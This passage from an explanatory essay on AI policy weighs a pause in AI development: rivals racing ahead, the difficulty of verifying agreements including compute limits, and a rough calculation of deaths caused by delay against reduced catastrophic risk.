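All these proposals face Vinge's objection that rivals will not hold back. OpenAI says that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. If only American companies slowed down, a less careful developer elsewhere might take the lead. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one side, but a weaker one against a short pause, because a company that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be first.

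An agreement between rivals would need a way to check that each one kept it. This is hard even with a willing company. In its study of Anthropic, METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. A government would have far more trouble measuring the pace of progress in an uncooperative country. Chips and electricity are easier to measure, so a treaty limiting computing power would be easier to verify than one limiting capability. But it would restrain AI less and less as software improved.

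Delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. With more than 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Christiano would probably think that easy to achieve, while Klainerman, who does not expect runaway AI, would see mostly the deaths caused by waiting.

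The calculation also assumes that people use the year well. If researchers learned nothing about controlling AI in that time, those people would die because of the delay and nobody would be safer. The delay could even increase the danger by letting a more reckless rival catch up. This is a reason to prefer OpenAI's proposal, which would let companies pass limits once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards, over a pause of fixed length.
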